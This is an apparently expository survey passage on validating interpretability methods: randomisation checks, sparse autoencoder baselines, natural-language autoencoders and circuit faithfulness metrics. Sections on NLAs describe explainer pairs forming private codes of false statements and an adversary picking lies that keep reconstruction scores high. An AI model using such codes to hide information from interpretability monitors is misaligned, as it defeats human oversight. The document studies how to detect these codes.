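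### When two maps count as similar

Different similarity measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether randomisation changed an explanation. If three pixels score 10, 11 and 12 before randomisation and 12, 11 and 10 after it, the maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −1. This happens in practice with smooth maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image model's built-in explanations from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 but a rank correlation of −0.163. The top tenth of the patches overlapped by 11%, about what chance would produce.

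SSIM has problems too. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that randomised versions of Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high even though the pattern had moved. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues' finding that some structure from the input survives when randomisation starts at the output.

Researchers still find methods whose explanations barely change when the model is randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a classifier, and maps from a method called SplitLRP still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. This is weaker evidence than a failure under full randomisation, because all the earlier layers kept their trained weights. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran the test on Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and every method's maps collapsed once the whole network was randomised.

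*GeoXplain* says that passing these tests does not establish scientific validity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls them necessary but not sufficient. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on what the test randomised. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass because it would draw a different map for each network, but its maps would be meaningless.

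### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of each model and of several randomised copies, then measured auto-interpretability. A language model described what activates each latent, then used the description to judge which marked words in new texts had activated it.

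Scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which brought scores close to chance.

The SAEs may have worked correctly, since each was trained on the network it was meant to describe, and a random network still has structure. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is also a sum of a few directions. A random network can therefore have latents that fire on a single word, and a description of such a latent can be accurate. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks amplify this structure.

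Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured each latent's entropy, which is how widely its activity is spread across different words. A latent that fires only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but it tended to be lower in the randomised ones. The researchers conclude that a high auto-interpretability score does not show that an SAE has learned something from a trained model, but they do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

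Comparisons between trained and random models can also mislead. In *SAEBench* (2025), SAEs for a random Pythia model beat those for the trained one on targeted probe perturbation (TPP). But TPP relies on concept detectors, which were much less accurate to begin with on the random model, so the scores may not be comparable.

### A significance test with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper cites similar results for random networks from attribution, SAEs, circuit discovery and probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept in activations. It recommends a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and counts the number k that score at least as high as the trained one.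 The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, p is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none matches the trained network and 3/21 (about 0.14) if two do.

Full randomisation is an easy test to pass, so the paper also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block of layers, randomly rotating the activations at one layer or using a partly trained version of the model. Each rules out a different alternative explanation. For example, if a probe works equally well when every layer except the word vectors is random, the information was probably already in the word vectors.

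Several of these controls require no retraining and no more compute than one run of the model, so anyone with the weights could use them on a very large model. Shuffling the training labels requires a second training run, which is impractical at that scale.

### Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct without recovering

A tester can also leave the model unchanged and randomise the explainer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs, after testing fully trained SAEs on synthetic activations.

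The researchers generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each sample by adding about 20 of them together. In one setting every direction was equally likely to appear, while in the other a few were common and most were rare. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and used about 20 at a time, matching the data. The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

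Three of the four SAE types had an explained variance of 0.67 to 0.73 but recovered few of the true directions. When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some were more common than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common.

As with Matching Pursuit on SynthSAEBench, overlapping directions allowed good reconstruction without the true directions. Among 3,200 random directions, the closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Subtracting the part of the vector along that direction leaves about 88% of its squared length, and repeating this 20 times leaves roughly a tenth.

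TopK, the fourth type, recovered 99.9% of the directions when they were equally common and 43% when they were not. It requires exactly 20 active latents in every sample, which the researchers suggest leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also did best when the researchers tested the same SAE types on SynthSAEBench, so SAEs do not always fail to recover features.

### Partly random SAEs on real models

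An SAE has an encoder, which determines which latents fire, and a decoder, which stores their directions. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines. The frozen-decoder baseline keeps the decoder's random starting directions throughout training. The frozen-encoder baseline keeps the encoder's random starting weights and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen baseline, the decoder directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

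The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is sparse probing with a single latent, where chance is 0.5. Editing tests whether changing latents can switch the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its output for the city's language as French. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

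| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On auto-interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The paper's summary says the baselines match trained SAEs, but this is based on comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each metric. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but falls well short on editing. The researchers also ran significance tests on two SAE types at three places in two language models, with three training runs each. The trained SAE was significantly better than baselines with a fully frozen part in 39 of 48 comparisons of probing and editing, but significantly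 better than the soft-frozen baseline in only 2 of 12.

The strongest evidence therefore comes from the least random baseline. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a new, learned one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 allows substantial learning.

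Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match by luck, but a partial match could still be enough to detect or edit a concept. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which caps the learned part at 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops are better evidence than the probability calculation that the metrics do not require accurate directions.

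### A weak metric or an empty explainer

A strong random baseline may mean that the metric is weak, and editing is a clear example. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to alter the target fact but leave every other fact alone. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, all the SAEs, both trained and frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the metric could hardly have separated a good SAE from a useless one.

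Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. They are less careful about TopK, whose frozen versions also scored close to the trained one on Gemma. They take this as a sign that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over. But if these metrics can't certify that an SAE has found the right features, the similar scores don't show that TopK failed to find them.

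Chanin tested a more thoroughly random SAE, with both halves randomised and a threshold set so that about as many latents fired as in a trained SAE for Gemma. It scored 0.69 on auto-interpretability (against 0.79 for the trained SAE), 0.74 on probing with five latents (against 0.86) and 0.29 on editing (against 0.70). These metrics can detect a completely random SAE, but someone who saw 0.74 without the baseline might take it for a modest success. Sparse probing had not revealed the fault in the SAE with shuffled output directions. That SAE's auto-interpretability score also stayed at 0.79, but its editing score fell to 0.29.

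*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that random features had uninterpretable effects on a model's output, even in late layers. It may therefore be harder for a random SAE to match a trained one on a score based on those effects. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each metric separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training the baselines is practical for models of this size.

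## Consistency checks: agreement, repeat runs and reconstruction

A consistency check compares an explainer's output with a result it should match, unlike a randomised control, where the two should differ. That result can be another explainer's output, the same explainer's output after retraining or, for a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), the original activation, which is compared with the NLA's reconstruction. Consistency checks don't need a planted behaviour or a known mechanism, so testers can use them on almost any model whose internals they can read, although two matching results can both be wrong.

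### Agreement between explainers

Two explainers often explain the same output differently, and a user who doesn't know the correct explanation has no obvious way to choose between them. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, and it can arise even when neither explainer has made an error. Suppose a fire alarm outputs the larger of two sensor readings, f = max(smoke, heat), with smoke at 1 and heat at 0.9. With a baseline of zero, three attribution methods give these scores.

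| Method | Smoke | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |

The three methods assign credit differently because they measure different things, and each result is correct for what it measures. Leave-one-out gives smoke little credit because the output falls only to 0.9 without it. Shapley values split the credit because either sensor alone would have produced a high output. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to smoke because smoke is the larger reading at every point on the path from the baseline.

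Disagreement reveals a fault when two programs are supposed to compute the same quantity. For example, path-dependent TreeSHAP disagrees with the exact interventional Shapley values on the two equivalent decision trees, so it would mislead a user who expected those values.

Agreement between explainers is good evidence that they are right only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two explainers each name the most important of ten features, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong features, both are right 49% of the time and both name the same wrong feature 1% of the time. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time. But if they make identical errors on the same inputs, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time.

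Popular attribution methods share many assumptions. In the noise-subtraction example, SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME all gave a negative score to the suppressor, which was not linked to the disease. A clinician would be wrong to treat the three scores as independent evidence of a link, because none of the methods uses any information about how the data arose.

Agreement between explanation methods for language models may not confirm the details of either explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) checked whether active SAE features supported the claims in their NLA explanations. They found strong overall agreement, even though many specific claims were false. SAE features tend to represent broad concepts, so a feature for Korean history would fit both a true claim that a text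 is about Korean history and a false claim that it names a particular king.

### Training the same explainer again

A tester can avoid comparing different definitions by training the same kind of explainer twice and comparing the results. If an SAE finds the features a model uses, a second SAE trained on that model should find them too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

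Ghosh and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects this. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each latent with a distinct latent in the reference, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent has a counterpart if it has the same partner in both pairings. It counts as shared if the cosine similarity also exceeds 0.7 in both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

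| Type of SAE | Activations | Latents with a counterpart | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| Standard | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| Standard | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| Standard | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

A latent and its counterpart can have very different descriptions. In one moderately similar pair, the description of the small SAE's latent covered medical topics such as cancer, while its partner's covered mathematical expressions and code. In a very similar pair, both latents responded to comparative words followed by "than" or "as".

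Reconstruction scores barely reflected these differences. On a measure of how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect, one standard SAE scored 0.993 after 5 million activations and 0.995 after 500 million. A developer who tracked only this score would have stopped training long before the features settled.

The study varied the amount of data rather than the random starting point, so it doesn't show how closely two SAEs trained on 500 million activations would match. The agreement it found may also be too high, because the SAEs probably started from the same random weights and some of the matches could reflect that. In two of the three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of latents. In an extreme case, two of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder SAEs with the same starting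 values would share every decoder direction, although neither decoder had learned anything.

### When several explanations are correct

Low overlap between two SAEs does not prove that their features are wrong. If a model had 100,000 real features and each SAE found a random 16,000 of them, every latent in both would be correct, even though the SAEs would share only about 16% of their features.

The same activations can also have several equally good descriptions. The point (2, 1) is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but it is also 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1). Both descriptions use two directions, so preferring fewer active latents doesn't favor either one. Something like this may explain why SAEs differ between runs. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the features that vary between runs lie in small subspaces that stay the same. The SAEs may therefore be finding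 the same subspace and describing it with different axes.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if they have the same objective, their samples represent the same overall distribution, and training gets close to the best solution. That solution must also be unique, apart from the numbering of the latents. More data cannot make it unique if the model's activations allow several best solutions.

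Explanations of a network's mechanism have this problem too. Consider a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

h₁ = max(0, x + y), h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

Two different explanations predict every output correctly. In the logical one, h₁ detects "x or y", h₂ detects "x and y", and the output is "x or y but not both". In the arithmetical one, h₁ counts the ones in the input, h₂ is the carry digit, and the output is the count minus twice the carry.

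An intervention can distinguish the arithmetical explanation from the logical one. When the input is (1, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Replacing h₁ with its value for (1, 1), which is 2, changes the output from 1 to 2. The arithmetical explanation predicts this change, but the logical one predicts no change, because "x or y" is true for both inputs.

Interventions can support more than one correct circuit. Suppose a network computes the same positive number in two components, u and v, and outputs max(u, v). A method like ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, would remove whichever component it tested first and keep the other. Either component is enough to produce the output, so two runs could disagree without either being wrong. If every run used the same order, they would all agree, but the chosen circuit still wouldn't be the only correct one.

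### How an NLA turns an activation into text and back

Reconstruction checks an explanation against the activation itself, so it does not depend on a second explainer being right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic build each NLA from two copies of the language model being explained. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word's vector and writes a short English description z, which serves as the explanation. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It receives only this description and returns an estimate AR(z) of the activation.

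Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the estimate, with all activations scaled to length 1:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. In the open versions, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that gave the smallest error. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

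FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The loss does not require readable text, and without preparation the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as an input. Anthropic therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. A penalty during reinforcement learning keeps the verbaliser close to its initial style. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the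 reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

### Why researchers took reconstruction as evidence

The reconstructor's only input is the text, so anything it recovers about a particular activation must come from the text. A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) therefore shows that the text contains information about the activation. Software testers use the same reasoning when they run a program's output through an inverse program.

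Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that explanations became more informative as FVE rose. On five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, scores improved during training for NLAs on three Claude models. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. FVE was a poor guide to differences between models, since the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but the best scores on four of the five tests.

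Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, confirmed that an NLA's explanations convey more than a text's general topic. They used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They gave a language model only an NLA's explanation and asked it a question, such as who lent the book. They compared the probability of the right answer when the explanation came from the right text with the probability when it came from the other text. The gap grew quickly in early training on all three models they tested.

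### Looking for a hidden code

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. The text might read as ordinary English while the reconstructor relied on something other than its meaning, such as the choice between two synonyms. This was a realistic possibility, because early runs without the warm start sometimes produced garbled text even as FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening an explanation to a few sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, lowered FVE much more. But these changes also remove information, so the larger drop is not evidence of a code.

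In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) ran a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model that had not trained with the NLA reworded the NLA's explanations. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as replacing the explanation with one for a different conversation, and shuffling all the words moved it 15.2% as far. However, about 1 rewrite in 20 moved it more than 25% as far, and a reader could not tell from the text which ones would.

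Paraphrase and translation tests would miss a code made of false statements. Suppose the explainer learned to write "mirror" whenever a story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor learned to read "mirror" as "lamp". A paraphrase or a French translation ("miroir") would preserve the false statement, and the reconstructor could still recover the lamp.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. The texts were generated from templates, so their true content was known exactly. Dingeto changed one word in an explanation and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on words that were false. With a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations, most of this dependence disappeared while the dependence on true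 words remained, so the codes were private to the pair. A tester can look for such codes in large NLAs by training an independent reconstructor, though this result doesn't show that large NLAs have them.

### How often the claims are true

Even without a code, an NLA's explanations can contain made-up claims. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another language model to split explanations into claims and check each one against the text the target model had been reading. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about the text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about details.

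The false claims were usually related to the subject of the text. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's explanation described a reference to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" (the royal annals of the Joseon dynasty) that the text did not contain. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. These trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. They expected the difference between true and false claims to make false claims rarer as training continued, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

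Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased with FVE. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. When a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave it as both "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

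A claim that the text doesn't support can still be right about the activation. If the model is planning its next sentence, an accurate description of the plan may have no support in the text so far. These rates therefore measure errors about the input, which a tester can check. They don't measure how often an NLA is right about anything else.

### Starting an NLA from false descriptions

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested the reconstruction check. The experimenters trained one NLA normally. For the warm start of another, they asked Claude to write false statements instead of its best guesses. If good reconstruction required true descriptions, reinforcement learning should either have corrected the second NLA or left it with a much lower FVE.

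| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Here "plausible" means true of the text, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,000 new samples. The NLA first trained on false statements reconstructed almost as well as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning made claims less plausible while FVE rose. The reconstruction scores alone, 0.70 and 0.68, would have given no reason to suspect that one NLA had learned from false statements.

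Reinforcement learning removed text that served no purpose. In another version, every summary in the warm start ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, probably because explanations had a length limit and it carried no information about the activation. Training does not create the same pressure to remove false statements that help reconstruction.

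The experimenters propose two reasons why false descriptions could work so well. One is that a few true details account for most of their success. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. For a text about exercise that broke off at "exer", both NLAs named that fragment and got most of the rest wrong. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

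Alternatively, the false claims may be informative. Claude's inventions depend on the text it is reading, so a reconstructor could learn which falsehoods go with which texts. The result for the last paragraph favours the first explanation, though both could be true.

The experiment used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic had used 100,000 for the same model. Larger NLAs may behave differently. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims despite its worse reconstruction (an FVE of 0.61), which is also evidence against using FVE to judge accuracy.

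### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think the problem lies in what reconstruction requires of a description. They imagine an activation described as occurring on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words identifies the activation, while the part about softening bad news describes what it does.

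If the explanation's other words are enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, deleting the claim about bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. An explanation can therefore describe an activation well enough to reconstruct it and still be wrong about what the model is doing.

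One objection is that descriptive words do affect reconstruction. Anthropic's researchers replaced "rewarded" with "penalised" in an explanation and changed the model's behaviour by steering it with the difference between the two reconstructions. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word picks out a different region of activation space, and that only the model's behaviour showed what this region does. This is a good reason not to treat the score as proof. But their conclusion that the descriptive part has no effect at all on reconstruction goes too far, because a true description could still bring the reconstruction closer on average, by an amount that experiments would have to measure.

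Denamganaï's study measured this for claims about the input. It gave the reconstructor an NLA's explanation and several alternatives, then counted how often the original explanation produced the reconstruction closest in direction to the real activation. The original did so in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations, but in 60% of comparisons with a copy of itself that had one claim changed. The 95% interval for the second result ran from 47% to 73%, so it is compatible with guessing.

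The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to facts. Edits that changed a fact, such as one that only replaced "trademark" with "copyright", increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The 60% may understate the reconstructor's sensitivity to truth, because the test assumes the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B NLA were unsupported or contradicted, though they tested different texts. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. A better test would first check the original claim against the conversation.

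Dingeto's audit of a released Qwen NLA avoids that assumption by testing only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim. Replacing each of 1,517 specific claims with an alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse in about 2% of cases. This figure is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the topic. Simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered the general topic about three times as well as specific facts, so many of the details may be missing from the activation and filled in by the verbaliser.

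### Attempts to repair the check

The most direct fix is to reward the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto tried two ways of doing this. Both raised the reward, but a separate audit found no improvement in the claims. The verbaliser had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, trains the target model instead of the NLA. As the model learns to predict text, it is trained jointly with small linear probes that recover chosen facts from its activations, so it learns to keep those facts in a form that a probe can read. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, a small language model, with certain words chosen as the facts to preserve.

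| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words stated by the NLA that were in the text | 6% | 44% |
| AUROC of a new probe at separating true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| The same, after an adversary chose lies that kept the reconstruction score high | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The adversary's edits removed about 87% of the reconstruction score's penalty for a lie, so the score was of little use against deliberate deception. The probe still detected most of the lies because it takes the activation as input, which the adversary could not edit.

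However, RECAP needs the right answers during training. Researchers can supply them for words in a text, but not for a hidden goal nobody knows about. RECAP also requires further training of the model, and it protects only the chosen facts. A fact may be easy to read from an activation and still have little influence on the model. When Dingeto altered the activations, the model's behaviour barely changed.

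Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The explanation therefore doesn't improve the accuracy of a reconstructor that must give one answer, and the verbaliser gets no reward for it.

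The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" identifies it as "right". The verbaliser earns a reward whenever its text helps remove the noise, so text that narrows down the possibilities can earn a reward even when their average stays the same.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing faults per explanation, standard NLA | Writing faults per explanation, Flow-NLA |
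|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. But most of their claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward doesn't require the claims to be true either.

Training for longer does not reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims with extensions such as using activations from several layers and positions. They tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, detect that a hint had misled a model and catch silent fabrications. Every score improved early in training, but some fell with further training. A developer who trains until FVE stops rising may therefore get a less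 useful NLA.

Denamganaï suggests training NLAs to prefer true accounts over closely matched false ones, which would again require someone to know which accounts are true. Šekrst and Geld would leave the NLA unchanged and report the two parts of each explanation separately, marking any claim about what an activation does as a hypothesis until it passes an independent test. A tester could edit the claim and compare the reconstructions from the original and edited explanations. If they are the same, the reconstruction score does not support the claim. If they differ, the tester can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

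## Checking explanations by the predictions they support

Most explanations imply what a model would do if something changed. If an image classifier recognises birds by the branches they sit on, removing the branch should change its answer. A tester can check this by editing the photograph and running the classifier again, using the model's own behaviour as the test oracle.

It is an oracle only for the prediction, though, because Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers by different methods. Researchers can distinguish these methods by changing values inside a network, so those who study circuits usually test them this way.

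### Removing everything outside a circuit

If a circuit really does a particular job, the model should still do that job when a tester disables, or ablates, everything else. Take the prompt "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to", and let m be the model's score for "Ann" minus its score for "Bob". Researchers often define the circuit's faithfulness as

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

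where m(nothing) is the result with every component ablated. If m is 5 for the whole model, 4 for the circuit and 1 for nothing, the faithfulness is 3/4. It can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that push against the right answer.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit includes everything that matters. In a network that outputs max(u, v), where u and v compute the same number, u alone has a faithfulness of 1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also measures completeness, by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. If the circuit is complete, this should do as much damage as ablating everything. In the example, v still produces the right output after u is ablated, so the circuit containing only u fails this test.

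### The score depends on the replacement

Ablating a component replaces its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many prompts, and resampling uses its activation from a different prompt. Mean ablation and resampling remove information that varies between prompts but keep whatever is the same in all of them.

The choice of ablation method can change which circuit is correct, even in a network compiled from a known program. In frac_prevs, the connection from the input to the second attention layer carries the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the circuit needs this connection. Resampling replaces them with the positions from another input, which are the same, so the circuit works without it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*,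 tested three circuit-discovery methods on this network and one other. All three methods, which relied on resampling, seemed to make mistakes when compared with the correct circuit under zero ablation, but they perfectly recovered the correct circuit under resampling.

The standard GPT-2 circuit for the indirect-object task originally had a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable choices, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, could push the score above 100% or below 0%. They regard the choice of ablation as part of defining the question. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next, while under mean ablation that is taken as given and the circuit only has to explain how the model selects the right name.

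One response is to standardize the replacement activations. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery and related methods, pairs each prompt with a fixed altered version that supplies them. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and reports the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 when it used the altered prompts to search for circuits and 0.29 when it used average activations. Random circuits scored 0.75.

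Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because the first search used the same replacement as the evaluation. On a small network with a known circuit, searching with averages did slightly better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.73). The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the advantage on GPT-2 came from matching the evaluation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, instead reports scores for several ablation methods side by side.

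Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, so it tests the explanation's claims about what each part of the circuit represents. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation on their sparse networks. In early experiments, they found that even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy.

### Choosing between two circuits

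Researchers use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits, so a score with an arbitrary scale could still be useful if it ranked them correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, then checked on 100 new prompts how often it gave the model's answer. (For one task, comparing years, they counted correct answers instead.)

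When resampling was used throughout on four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. The loss was usually small, averaging one or two percentage points. When the faithfulness score came from zero ablation, this happened in 38% to 44% of pairs, and the average loss for one method was about 12 points.

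The comparison favours resampling because Geng and colleagues always used it to decide which circuit was better. A circuit can't run alone, so even the final test needs a replacement for the rest of the model. The errors under resampling are more informative, because in that case both measurements used the same kind of replacement.

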